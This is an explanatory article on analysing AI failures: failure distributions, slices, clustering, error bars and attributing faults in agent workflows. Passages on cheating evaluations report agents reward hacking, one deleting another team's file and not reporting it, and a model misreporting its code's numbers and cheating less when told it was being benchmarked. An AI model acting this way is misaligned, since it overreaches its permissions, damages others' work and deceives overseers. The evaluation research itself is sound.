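# Error rates and failure distributions: how grouping a model's errors guides repair

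## What an error rate leaves out

Error analysis is the study of the cases a machine-learning system gets wrong. It applies to classifiers, which label inputs such as photographs or X-rays, and to AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps and call software tools as they go. The usual measure is the error rate, the share of all test cases that fail. Benchmarks and product announcements tend to lead with it because a single number makes systems easy to rank. Someone repairing a system also needs to know which kinds of failure make up the rate and how large each kind is. Researchers have built many methods that group failures automatically, in the hope that one change will remove a whole group. Establishing whether the grouping itself improves repairs is harder than the idea's appeal suggests.

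### Two systems with the same error rate

Two hypothetical agents, A and B, each attempt the same 1,000 office tasks, such as booking a trip or checking an invoice. A *failure* is a run that does not pass a stated test, which here might be a comparison with an answer key. Each run leaves a *trace*, the full record of prompts, intermediate steps, tool calls and outputs. A and B each fail on 100 tasks, so both have an error rate of 10%.

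An error rate depends on the test as well as the system. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the rates at which models cheat in evaluations run by Britain's AI Security Institute. A run counts as cheating if the model goes outside the permitted scope or takes an action that the rules explicitly prohibit. A language-model monitor reads each trace to decide, and because it may miss some cheating, the institute treats its results as lower bounds.

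Now suppose an engineer reads all 200 failed traces. In 60 of A's, the agent's date parser swapped the day and month, reading 03/04/2026 as 4 March when the client meant 3 April. A's other 40 failures are unrelated to one another, and so are B's 100. The 60 share a *failure mode*, a recurring kind of failure that a person can identify by what goes wrong, where, or why.

If the engineer repairs the parser, A goes from 100 failures to 40, an error rate of 4%. The best single repair to B removes one failure and leaves an error rate of 9.9%, so B's engineers would need 60 separate repairs to reach 4%. These figures assume that each repair fixes every failure it targets and breaks nothing else. If the new parser handles only 45 of the 60 dates and breaks five tasks that used to pass, A ends with 60 failures, or 6%.

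A *slice* is a set of inputs that share a property, including those the system gets right, whereas a failure mode contains only failures. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 tasks involve a date. System A fails on 68 of these (the 60 parsing failures plus 8 of the unrelated ones) and on 32 of the other 800, so its error rate is 34% on the date slice and 4% everywhere else. An engineer who knows nothing about the parser can find this difference, because the calculation needs only the inputs and the pass-or-fail verdicts. The engineer has to read the traces to learn why the date slice has a higher error rate.

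A slice's contribution to the overall error rate is its share of the tasks multiplied by its own error rate. The date slice contributes 0.2 × 34%, or 6.8 of A's 10 percentage points. A *failure distribution* gives this contribution for every kind of failure.

### Cheating rates over 25 scenarios

The same ambiguity arises with real systems. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. For each of 20 models, Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one such run, in which an agent assigned to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a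 report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a rate of 4.1%.

If all 25 scenarios have the same number of runs, each can add at most 4 percentage points to the average. A rate of about 4% could therefore come from a model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24, in a quarter of its runs in only four scenarios, or in one run out of 25 in every scenario. The average alone is no reason to favor one of these patterns for Fable 5.2. A confidence interval would not settle the question either. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, but that range describes uncertainty about the average and doesn't show how the cheating is spread across scenarios.

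In the first case, a developer's obvious next step is to read the runs from the one bad scenario and look for what sets it apart. In the last case, the developer has no such starting point and probably has to change something general, such as the training. According to Faisal, Gray Swan publishes its data by environment as well as by model, and a repair team would want the breakdown by environment first.

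Cheating was concentrated in a few environments on a different benchmark, which Goodhart Labs is still developing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports early results in which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 0% of runs in almost every environment. Only two environments had a substantial number of cheating runs, but the average over the whole benchmark was still roughly 10%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it has no bearing on how Gray Swan's 4.1% divides up, but it suggests that something like the one-bad-scenario pattern can occur in practice.

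The same post also shows that skimming traces can mislead. On a first skim, peralice thought buggy graders were flagging honest runs. A closer reading showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code, in ways that changed what the solution did. The cheating rate also depended on the wording of the prompt. In one environment, adding one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% of runs to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

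### Embeddings, clusters and mixtures

An engineer can read 200 traces, but with 200,000, a program has to do some of the sorting, so each case must first be converted into a form the program can compare. An *embedding* is a list of numbers, or vector, that a trained neural network produces for a text or an image so that similar items get nearby vectors. Real embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to illustrate the next step, because each failure can then be plotted as a point on graph paper.

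Put eight failures on the paper. Four lie at (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2), and four at (7, 6), (8, 5), (8, 7) and (9, 6). *Clustering* means dividing such points into groups whose members lie close together. In k-means, probably the best-known method, the user fixes the number of groups beforehand. With two groups, the program:

1. picks two provisional centres, for example the points (2, 3) and (8, 5);
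2. assigns every point to the nearer centre;
3. moves each centre to the average position of its points;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Here the centres move to (2, 2) and (8, 6) in the first round and stay there.

Now add a ninth failure at (5, 4), exactly halfway between the two centres. k-means has to put it wholly in one group or the other. A *Gaussian mixture model* can divide it. The model treats the points as draws from several overlapping bell-shaped clouds, each with its own weight, centre and spread. With two clouds, the probability density at a point *x* is

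p(x) = π₁ N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + π₂ N(x; μ₂, Σ₂)

where the weights π₁ and π₂ add up to one, and N is a bell-shaped density with centre μ and spread Σ. The probability that the point belongs to the first cloud is the first term divided by the whole sum. If the clouds have the same round shape and size, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the ninth failure belongs to the first with probability 60%. If the second cloud is twice as wide (a standard deviation of 2 in each direction, against 1), the answer swings to 96% for the second, because a narrow cloud hardly ever produces a point that far from its centre. To fit the model, a program alternates much as in k-means: it computes these membership probabilities, re-estimates the weights, centres and spreads from them, and goes round again.

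Neither method, run this way, checks whether the failures form real groups. If someone asks k-means for five groups among B's 100 unrelated failures, it will return five. How close together two failures land also depends on what the embedding network learned to treat as similar. A's date failures could easily land in two separate places, one for invoices and one for travel bookings, even though the same faulty parser causes both.

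### From sorting by hand to hidden strata

Machine-learning practitioners sorted errors by hand before anyone automated the job, and many still do. They pull a hundred or so wrong predictions, write a short note on what seems to have gone wrong in each, tally the notes, and start with the most common problem. This can turn up kinds of failure that nobody had thought of, but the results depend a lot on how patient and observant the reader is.

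Another approach starts with groups that someone already has reason to worry about. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. Two existing collections of face images, IJB-A and Adience, consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), and darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% and 7.4%. So they assembled a new set of images of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, of whom 21.3% were darker-skinned women. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The images were official portraits with little variation in pose or lighting, so awkward angles are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

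The overall error rate depends heavily on the make-up of the test set. A slice with an error rate of 34.7% adds about 1.5 percentage points to the overall rate if it makes up 4.4% of the test set, as in IJB-A, and about 7.4 points if it makes up 21.3%. A vendor could therefore have tested such a classifier on IJB-A and seen a respectable average.

Buolamwini and Gebru knew which attributes to check and could label them, but in medical imaging the groups on which a model does badly often have no label. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019) named this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A label such as "lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid tumours, central and peripheral ones, and a model may do far worse on some of these than on others while scoring well on the label as a whole. Their best-known example is pneumothorax,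 or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. A classifier did better on pneumothorax images that showed a drain than on those that did not. Correct detection matters most for the patients without a drain, because they are mostly the ones who have not yet been treated.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. They measured the effect in three ways. In *schema completion*, experts decide in advance which finer subclasses matter and label the test data accordingly. In *error auditing*, which is close to the old hand-sorting routine, a person looks through the model's outputs for patterns in its errors. In *algorithmic measurement*, simple unsupervised methods look for subsets that haven't been labeled. They found that these methods can help. Algorithmic measurement is an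 early form of what researchers now call slice discovery.

The problem persists seven years later. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) reports that *hidden strata* in current medical systems often follow technical, anatomical or demographic lines, and that the models rely on shortcut cues such as artefacts specific to one hospital site or traces of the care process, like the chest drain. The attributes developers already have often do not match these lines, so slicing by age, sex or scanner type can miss the hidden strata.

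*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) identifies a limitation of clustering the model's own embeddings to make up for the missing labels. Training pushes a deep network to ignore nuisance variation, such as small differences in how a machine acquired the image. If that variation causes some of the failures, the embeddings may hold little trace of it, and those failures will not form a cluster however good the method.

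### When a rate is enough

For some decisions, the error rate is enough. A buyer choosing between finished systems doesn't need to know how the failures group if the systems will face the same mix of tasks as in the test and every failure loses the buyer the same amount. That buyer should take the system with the lower error rate, provided the test was large enough to separate the two. A and B both have error rates of 10%, so the buyer has no reason to prefer either.

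Choosing between A and B by coin toss stops being reasonable once the mix of tasks changes. At an accounting firm where half of all tasks involve a date, A would fail on 19% of them (34% of the date tasks and 4% of the rest). B would stay at 10% if it fails equally often on date tasks and other tasks. At a firm whose tasks never involve dates, A would fail on only 4% and be the better choice by a wide margin. Gray Swan's average has the same limitation for a buyer, since it weights all 25 scenarios equally, while a company's agents might spend most of their time in situations like two or three of them.

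Unequal costs have a similar effect. Suppose a misread date makes a payment late and costs £200, while any other failure costs £5 of someone's time. Over the original 1,000 tasks, A's failures cost £12,200, and B's cost £500 if none of them involves a misread date.

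## Failures as a distribution over error descriptions

For systems A and B, the failure distribution was a short list of numbers, one for each kind of failure. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Failure-Driven Workflow Refinement*, turn this idea into a mathematical objective for repairing agent workflows, which are predefined arrangements of language-model calls, tools and checks. They propose that an optimiser should shrink the failure distribution instead of raising an overall score. Their objective is the ordinary error rate, but the distribution still helps an engineer decide where to make a change.

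### Expected failure mass

When a workflow W fails on a task, a program can record in fixed fields which step went wrong and how, then turn that description into a vector s, the *failure signature*. All possible signatures together make up the failure signature space, F. Zhang and colleagues assume that each workflow has a probability density p(s | W) over this space, high around the errors it makes often and low elsewhere. They look for the workflow with the smallest *expected failure mass*:

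M(W) = ∫ p(s | W) ds

where the integral runs over the whole of F.

Taken literally, this doesn't work, because every probability density integrates to 1, so M(W) would be 1 for any workflow that ever fails. A workflow that fails once in a million tasks would score the same as one that fails every time, and an optimiser would have nothing to minimise.

But Zhang and colleagues also write that a perfect workflow has p(s | W) = 0 everywhere, and that the usual success rate approximates 1 − M(W). Both statements require p(s | W) to be a *sub-density*, which works like a density but may integrate to less than 1. It is the product of two factors:

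p(s | W) = P(fail | W) × f(s | fail, W)

Here f is a proper density over failures, given that a run has failed. Because f integrates to 1, M(W) equals the error rate, P(fail | W). In system A, the date parser caused 60 of the 100 failures, so f assigns that mode 0.6 and p assigns it 0.06. The sum of p over all of A's failures is 0.10.

The workflow that minimises M(W) is therefore also the one that maximises the success rate. In the version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Zhang, Yang and colleagues still state their aim as minimising expected failure mass.

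Engineers who test autonomous vehicles and aircraft in simulation keep f and p apart. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, define the distribution over failed trajectories (complete simulated runs, written τ) as

p(τ | fail) = p(τ) · 1[τ fails] / μ

where 1[τ fails] is 1 for a failed run and 0 for any other, and μ is the total probability of failure. The numerator is a sub-density whose integral is μ. Similarly, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as three separate tasks.

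Zhang and colleagues use the symbol p for both. They assume that failures are samples from p(s | W), and they estimate it by fitting a Gaussian mixture model to failed runs only. This model can estimate f, but estimating p also requires the error rate. The difference matters after a repair. Suppose a system fails 100 of 1,000 tasks, 60 because of a date parser and 10 because of time-outs. A perfect repair to the parser leaves 40 failures, so the time-outs' share of failures rises from 10% to 25%, although the same ten tasks time out and their failure mass is still 1% of all tasks. Anyone comparing mixture weights before and after a repair should first multiply each set by the error rate at the time.

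### The information-collapse argument

If the objective is the same, any advantage of using the distribution has to come from what the optimiser learns during the search. Zhang and colleagues argue that existing methods suffer from *information collapse*: they reduce the long trace of each run to a single pass-or-fail signal, so the optimiser can't detect that twenty failures share an off-by-one error and has to search without that information. One system they criticise is AFlow, which searches over workflows written as code.

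The description fits only part of AFlow. According to Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), the program chooses which earlier workflow to build on by its score. A language model then rewrites that workflow using a record of earlier modifications and whether each one helped, along with logs of the predicted and expected outputs, so it can compare wrong answers with right ones. AFlow doesn't group the failures or identify which step caused each one, but its rewriting step receives more information than a list of which answers were right or wrong.

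GEPA, a program that improves the prompts in a workflow, is a clearer counterexample. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as maximising the expected value of an ordinary score between 0 and 1. For each update, GEPA runs the workflow on a small batch of tasks and gives a language model the traces, the scores and any text the grader produced, such as compiler errors. The language model proposes a new prompt for one part of the workflow, and GEPA keeps it as a candidate if the average score on the batch improves. Across six tasks, GEPA outperformed GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that learns from numerical rewards, by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer runs. GRPO changes the model's weights and GEPA changes only prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading traces. But GEPA does show that an optimiser can use detailed information about failures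 to maximise a plain score without estimating a failure density.

Pass-or-fail verdicts also give more information than their average if each is recorded with its task, as A's date slice showed. GEPA uses verdicts similarly, keeping prompts that score best on at least some individual tasks even if another prompt has a higher average.

The argument is sound against an optimiser that is given only an average, but weaker against one that is given individual verdicts or traces. It also does not separate two possible benefits: the detail in each failure description and the grouping of many descriptions. GEPA's results are evidence only for the first.

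### Dividing the rate by mode and by slice

If every failure belongs to exactly one mode, the error rate is the sum of the modes' masses, M = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ. It is also the sum of the contributions of non-overlapping slices, q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + …, where q is a slice's share of the tasks and e is its error rate. The two sums are useful for answering different questions when conditions change.

Take two customer-service agents, C and D, tested on the same 1,000 tasks.

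| Task type | Tasks | C's failures | D's failures | Cost per failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refunds | 500 | 20 | 70 | £40 |
| Address changes | 300 | 30 | 15 | £10 |
| Contract questions | 200 | 50 | 15 | £20 |

Agents C and D both have an error rate of 10%, but C's failures cost £2,100 in total and D's cost £3,250, so C is the better choice on cost. Suppose the agents move to a client that sends 200 refunds, 300 address changes and 500 contract questions. If the error rate for each task type stays the same, C fails on 16.3% of the new tasks and D on about 8%. D's failures also cost less, at £2,020 compared with £3,120 for C.

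Counting the failures of each type was enough to calculate the costs on the original test, but predicting the error rate on the new mix also requires the total number of tasks of each type, including those that passed. The prediction would be wrong if the new client's contract questions were harder than those in the test.

A distribution could support an objective that differs from the error rate only by weighting failures according to the harm they do. If c(s) is the harm from a failure with signature s, the integral of c(s) p(s | W) is the expected harm per task, and the workflow that minimises it may not be the one that fails least often. Zhang and colleagues' integral gives every failure the same weight. They acknowledge that targeting the most common failures may overlook rare but catastrophic ones, and suggest risk-aware objectives as future work.

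### A cluster of failures has no denominator

Suppose another system fails on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and 40 of the failures involve a date. A program that clusters the failures might well return these 40 as its largest group. Whether dates are a weakness depends on how many of the 1,000 tasks involve a date, which the cluster doesn't show.

If 400 tasks do, the error rate on date tasks is 40 out of 400, or 10%, exactly the average. The other 600 tasks fail at the same rate, and the cluster is large only because date tasks are common. If just 50 tasks involve a date, 40 of those 50 fail, an error rate of 80%, against 6.3% for the rest. The probability that a failure involves a date is 40% in both cases. What differs is the probability that a date task fails, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

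P(fail | date) = P(date | fail) × P(fail) / P(date)

The failure mass of the date group is also the same in both cases, at 4% of all tasks, so repairing this group could lower the error rate by at most 4 percentage points. In the first case, though, the counts give no evidence that the dates have anything to do with the failures, and the engineer could spend a week on the date parser and find nothing wrong with it.

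Failure signatures can't show how many inputs contain a date, because a run that passed has no error to describe. Someone has to check all 1,000 inputs and mark the ones that do. An engineer can identify a failure mode defined by its cause without that count. If 40 traces show the parser swapping the day and month, the parser is faulty however many date tasks there were. The engineer still needs the count to predict what happens when the task mix changes.

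The way testers collect failures can distort the counts further. Delecki and colleagues point out that searches for failures in autonomous systems tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. A pool collected this way can contain a hundred versions of a failure that almost never happens in use. If testers know how far they departed from normal conditions, they can correct for it with *importance weights*, which count each run τ as p(τ)/q(τ), its probability in normal use divided by its probability in the test. For example, if date tasks are five times as common in the test as in normal use, each date failure counts as a fifth of a failure. For a pool assembled from bug reports, q is usually unknown.

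### Related test items and the error bar

Zhang and colleagues state three assumptions behind their objective: failures are independent draws from the same distribution, the signature space captures everything relevant about a failure, and the density can be estimated from a finite number of failures.

Independent failures can still cluster. If users' tasks arrive independently and one faulty parser causes most of the failures, the signatures will be similar but still independent draws. They are no longer independent when the test contains many versions of the same task. Forty rewordings of one invoice may all fail together and form a dense cluster that might not appear with another test author's invoices.

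This affects even a plain error rate. With 1,000 independent tasks and a 10% error rate, the 95% confidence interval is about ±1.9 percentage points. Now suppose the tasks come in clusters of m related items, and the results of any two items in a cluster have correlation r. If a single result has variance σ², the sum of m results has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*, the variance of the estimate divided by what it would be with the same number of independent items. It is 1 when r is 0, and m when r is 1, because a whole cluster then gives no more information than one item. When cluster sizes vary, the average size gives a reasonable approximation, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). The paper traces the measure to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on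 surveys. The error bar widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

Even a small correlation matters. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works through the case of prompts written from templates. With r = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for ten prompts per template and 3.4 for 25. For the 1,000 tasks with a 10% error rate, the interval widens to ±2.6 points with ten prompts per template and ±3.4 points with 25. With 25, the test is only as precise as one with about 294 independent tasks. The interval for a single mode also widens, so a mode with a mass of 4% would have an interval of roughly 2% to 6%.

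Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that requires neither equal clusters nor a single value of r. The *clustered standard error* is

√( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

where SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of items, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same cluster. With an average success rate of 90%, two failures in one cluster add 0.81 per ordered pair, two passes add 0.01, and a pass with a failure subtracts 0.09. The error bar therefore widens mainly because failures occur together.

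Miller applied the formula to real results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. That is a design effect of about 9.3, so the test is about as precise as one with roughly 1,000 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. It was only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, which has fewer than four questions per passage.

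The correction can be much larger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance decisions, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and results on questions from the same rule have a correlation of about 0.90. This gives a design effect of about 40, which widens the confidence interval at 75% accuracy from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. After the correction, three leading models that had looked close but rankable were statistically indistinguishable.

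Comparisons between two models depend on how the *differences* in their results cluster. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured this for nine pairs of models ranked next to each other on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, treating its 14 subjects as clusters. The median design effect was only 1.88, but for two pairs it was 31.5 and 6.7, because the gap between those models came mostly from particular subjects. These estimates are rough because there are so few clusters, but a subject that accounts for most of the gap is still a good place for the weaker model's developers to start reading failures.

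### Choosing the space and estimating the density

The choice of signature space affects which failures look like neighbours, and therefore which modes a program finds. It doesn't change M(W), because each failed run counts once wherever it falls in the space.

How distance between signatures is measured also affects which region is densest. Suppose signatures lie on a line, with 30 failures spread over a stretch of length 1 and 60 over a stretch of length 4. The first group is denser, at 30 failures per unit of length against 15, but repairing the second would remove twice as many failures. Stretching part of the line would change the densities but not the counts. Zhang and colleagues describe finding the "densest" mode, but their formula picks the mode with the largest mixture weight. That is the better choice for reducing the error rate, because the weight measures a mode's share of the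 failures.

Estimating a density in a space with many dimensions takes an enormous amount of data. Zhang and colleagues quote a standard rate for a method that assumes little about the density's shape. With n failures in d dimensions, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d+4)). Halving the error takes 8 times as many failures in two dimensions and 128 times as many in ten. In 768 dimensions, the length of one common text embedding, the multiplier has 117 digits. Zhang and colleagues reach a far better rate, 1/√n, by assuming that the failures come from a mixture model with well-separated modes, which is much of what the clustering was supposed to establish.

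The paper's own experiments show how little data there can be. HumanEval, one of the benchmarks, has 164 programming problems, with 131 (80%) set aside for training. A single call to the base model solves about 87% of the benchmark. If the training problems are about as hard as the rest, the first round has around 17 failures for fitting a mixture model with five to ten components. Once the workflow solves 94%, about eight failures are left.

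A repair team needs only a rough estimate of the mass of the largest few modes, not the whole density, and can get it by counting once the groups are settled. If 60 of 100 independent failures share a mode, its share is 60%, give or take about 10 points. If 5 of 17 do, the share is 29%, give or take 22 points, and the largest mode could easily be the largest by chance.

### The greedy-reduction theorem

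The theoretical case for repairing one mode at a time is a theorem about a single step. Suppose an edit turns workflow Wₜ into Wₜ₊₁ and lowers the mass of the target mode by at least δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that

M(Wₜ₊₁) ≤ M(Wₜ) − δ + ε

where ε is a limit on the *spillover*, the failure mass that the edit adds outside the target mode. The core of the proof is bookkeeping. It splits the total mass into the part inside the mode and the part outside, then adds up the changes. The imperfect repair to A's date parser fits the pattern, with a δ of 4.5 percentage points and a spillover of 0.5.

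The theorem guarantees an improvement only if δ is larger than ε, and it doesn't prove that δ will be larger. In the main text, ε is on the order of L × B × μ. L limits how sharply the failure density can change between nearby signatures, B limits how much an edit can change the density at any point, and μ here is the volume of the signature space outside the target mode. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, that volume can be so large that the bound is useless.

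The appendix derives a tighter limit by assuming that an edit changes the density only inside the target mode and within a short distance of it. This limit is proportional to B²/L, so it shrinks as L grows, whereas the limit in the main text increases. A more serious problem is that the assumption rules out the side effects an engineer would worry about most. For example, an instruction to double-check every date might make the agent run out of time on long documents, and the resulting time-outs would have signatures far from those of the date errors.

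Repeating the step doesn't remove the difficulty. To show that the error rate keeps falling, Zhang and colleagues assume that δ exceeds ε by some fixed amount each time. Even then, the process may stop at a workflow that no single permitted edit improves, while a better one is several edits away.

Spillover therefore has to be measured by rerunning tasks that passed before the edit. Zhang and colleagues choose between candidate edits by trying them on ten failures from the target mode, which estimates δ but not ε. They report low spillover in their experiments, however.

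In one of their examples, the reported gain is smaller than the other figures imply. On MATH, a set of competition problems, about 30% of the failures involved factorising quadratic equations wrongly, and an edit resolved 85% of that mode. Even their finished workflow failed on 44% of the benchmark, so the edit should have raised accuracy by at least 0.30 × 0.85 × 44, or about 11 percentage points. They report a gain of 4.2%. New failures elsewhere could explain the difference, or the 85% success rate may not have held for the whole mode.

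## Turning a failed run into a structured description

Before anyone can estimate a failure distribution, a person or a program has to record what went wrong in each failed run and where. The later clustering uses only these descriptions, so it can't correct mistakes in them.

### Three accurate records of one run

*Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies 307 failures of ten workflows on Dify and Coze, two platforms where users assemble agents from ready-made blocks called nodes. The dataset, AgentFail, contains 293 failures from the researchers' own test runs and 14 from users' reports.

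In the paper's opening example, a user asked a travel workflow for a plan and got one that broke the time constraints. The problem appeared only at the last stage, which presents the result. The user worked back through seven connections between nodes, comparing inputs with outputs, and found that the planning agent had overlooked travel time when it divided up the task. The agent's prompt didn't specify any constraints for that step. The user then added an instruction to identify any feasibility factors that the request implied.

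At least three records of this run would be accurate. One gives the presentation node and the *symptom*, "plan does not fit the time available". Another gives the planning node and its mistake, "task breakdown leaves out travel time". A third gives the *root cause*, "planner's prompt lacks constraints". Clustering by symptom would group this run with every other run whose plan doesn't fit the schedule, including any caused by an out-of-date timetable. Clustering by root cause would group it with other failures of the same prompt, such as a plan that ignores the budget, and a single edit might repair them all.

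In 32% of the AgentFail cases, the failure appeared at a different node from the one that caused it. In over 10%, the error travelled more than 40% of the workflow's length before it appeared. The two nodes differed in about 40% of failures that began in language-model and agent nodes and in 45% of those that began in logic and control nodes.

Shares this large can change which node looks worst. Suppose a workflow has 100 failures, of which the planner causes 50, the presentation node 20 and three other nodes ten each. If 40% of the planner's failures first appear at the presentation node, and every other failure appears at the node that caused it, then counting by symptom assigns 40 failures to the presentation node and 30 to the planner. An engineer using those counts would start with the presentation node's prompt, even though the planner causes more failures.

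Many failures produce no error message to record. *MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite for multi-agent systems, reports that about 75% of failures in its tests were silent, meaning the run finished normally and returned a plausible but unusable answer.

### Which step to blame

A common way to assign blame is to ask whether the run would have succeeded if a given step had been right. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, made this precise. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake by agent i at step t, replace it with a correct action, and call the new run τ′. The mistake is a *decisive error* if

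Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If a run has several decisive errors, they blame the earliest. Ma and colleagues apply the same rule to nodes.

Choosing the earliest error makes sense when the later errors follow from it, but it is a convention. In the travel example, the presentation agent could perhaps have noticed the missing hours and corrected the plan. An engineer who blamed the first error would improve the planner, while one who blamed that last missed chance would add a final check, which might catch bad plans from any source. *DoVer*, which presents a debugging method for multi-agent systems, argues more generally that blaming a single step is often ill-posed because several different interventions can each repair the same failed task.

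The definition also depends on what happens after the corrected step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues correct the later actions too. Taken literally, this could make a harmless early slip decisive, since the run succeeds once everything after it is right. But if the later steps are left unchanged, a run with two independent fatal errors has no decisive step, because correcting either error leaves the other in place.

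Annotators usually don't carry out the correction. For the benchmark in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators read the trace and judged which step was the earliest cause, with suggestions from three language models to help on long runs. Labels made this way may be biased towards the models' suggestions.

Ma and colleagues built reruns into their automatic method. A language model first picks a few suspicious nodes. The program replaces each node's output with a corrected version, reruns the workflow, and identifies the earliest node whose correction turns the failure into a success as the cause. Accuracy was 46.3% without the reruns and 65.8% with them, so the method still identified the wrong node in about a third of cases with reruns.

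Sometimes a run fails for reasons other than the agent's behaviour. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) started with 100 failed runs of a tool-using agent and excluded 12 for this reason. Excluding them makes sense when testing a program that looks for agents' mistakes, but a repair team should keep such runs because a broken tool still affects the user.

### Free text or fixed fields

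A free-text note can record anything, but two notes about the same fault may share almost no words. Fixed fields make records comparable but lose whatever has no field. Who&When, a dataset by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, combines the two approaches. Each record names one agent and one step, and gives the reason in plain language.

TRAIL, a set of 148 annotated traces, allows several errors per run. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) lists the fields for each error: one of more than 20 categories, a location, the evidence, a description, and an impact level of low, medium or high. An engineer could use the impact level to weight failures by harm. But TRAIL has 841 errors, almost six per trace, and a run with six errors counts six times in any tally of categories, so the tallies don't add up to the error rate the way failure masses should.

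Programs can fill some fields by applying fixed rules. In *AgentFixer*, Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) describe fifteen checks that IBM uses on its agents, such as whether Python code is valid and whether an output has the required format. They attribute nearly 38% of task failures in production systems to parsing problems such as malformed output, which this kind of check is well suited to catch. However, a flagged problem isn't necessarily the cause of the failure, and they write that checks may flag more than 80% of model calls in complex workflows.

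Ma and colleagues tested how much a fixed list of possible causes helps a language model identify the root cause of a failure. The model was right in 9.6% of cases when it had only the trace and the workflow's configuration. Accuracy rose to 22.8% when it also had the fault's location, 27.4% with the list instead, and 45.6% with both. Part of the gain from the list is probably to be expected, because the correct answers come from it. In a separate test, automatic repairs succeeded more often when the repair program had the fault's location and its actual root cause.

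### The failure signature

The record that Zhang and colleagues use for their failure mass has just two fields. A language model reads the trace and returns the node that caused the failure, v, and a brief error message, z. The node becomes a *one-hot vector*, which has one place for each node in the workflow, with a 1 in the place of the faulty node and 0 everywhere else. An embedding network turns the message into a second vector. The failure signature joins the two end to end:

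s = onehot(v) ⊕ embed(z)

With 5 nodes and a 768-number message embedding, s has 773 numbers. The record has no separate field for the root cause, so in the travel example, the planner's incomplete prompt would appear in the record only if the language model happened to include it in the message.

The definition gives the two parts no explicit weights, but it is easy to add one by multiplying the one-hot vector by a number w. Take three invented failures of the travel workflow, with message embeddings of only two numbers, each of length 1:

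1. planner, "left out travel time", (1, 0)
2. planner, "ignored the hotel budget", (0.6, 0.8)
3. presentation node, "no time to travel between cities", (0.96, 0.28)

The squared distance between two signatures is the squared distance between their messages, plus 2w² if the nodes differ.

| Pair | Nodes | Distance, w = 0 | Distance, w = 0.5 | Distance, w = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | Same | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
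| 1 and 3 | Different | 0.28 | 0.76 | 1.44 |
| 2 and 3 | Different | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1.55 |

With w = 1, as in the original definition, the nearest neighbour of failure 1 is failure 2, which occurred at the same node. With w = 0.5, the nearest is failure 3, which has a similar message. The two are equally close at w = 0.6, where 0.08 + 2w² equals 0.8.

The better grouping depends on the repair. Rewriting the planner's prompt could fix failures 1 and 2 together. But suppose failure 3 also began in the planner, and the language model attributed it to the node where it surfaced. Then failure 3 belongs with failure 1, and a large w keeps them apart.

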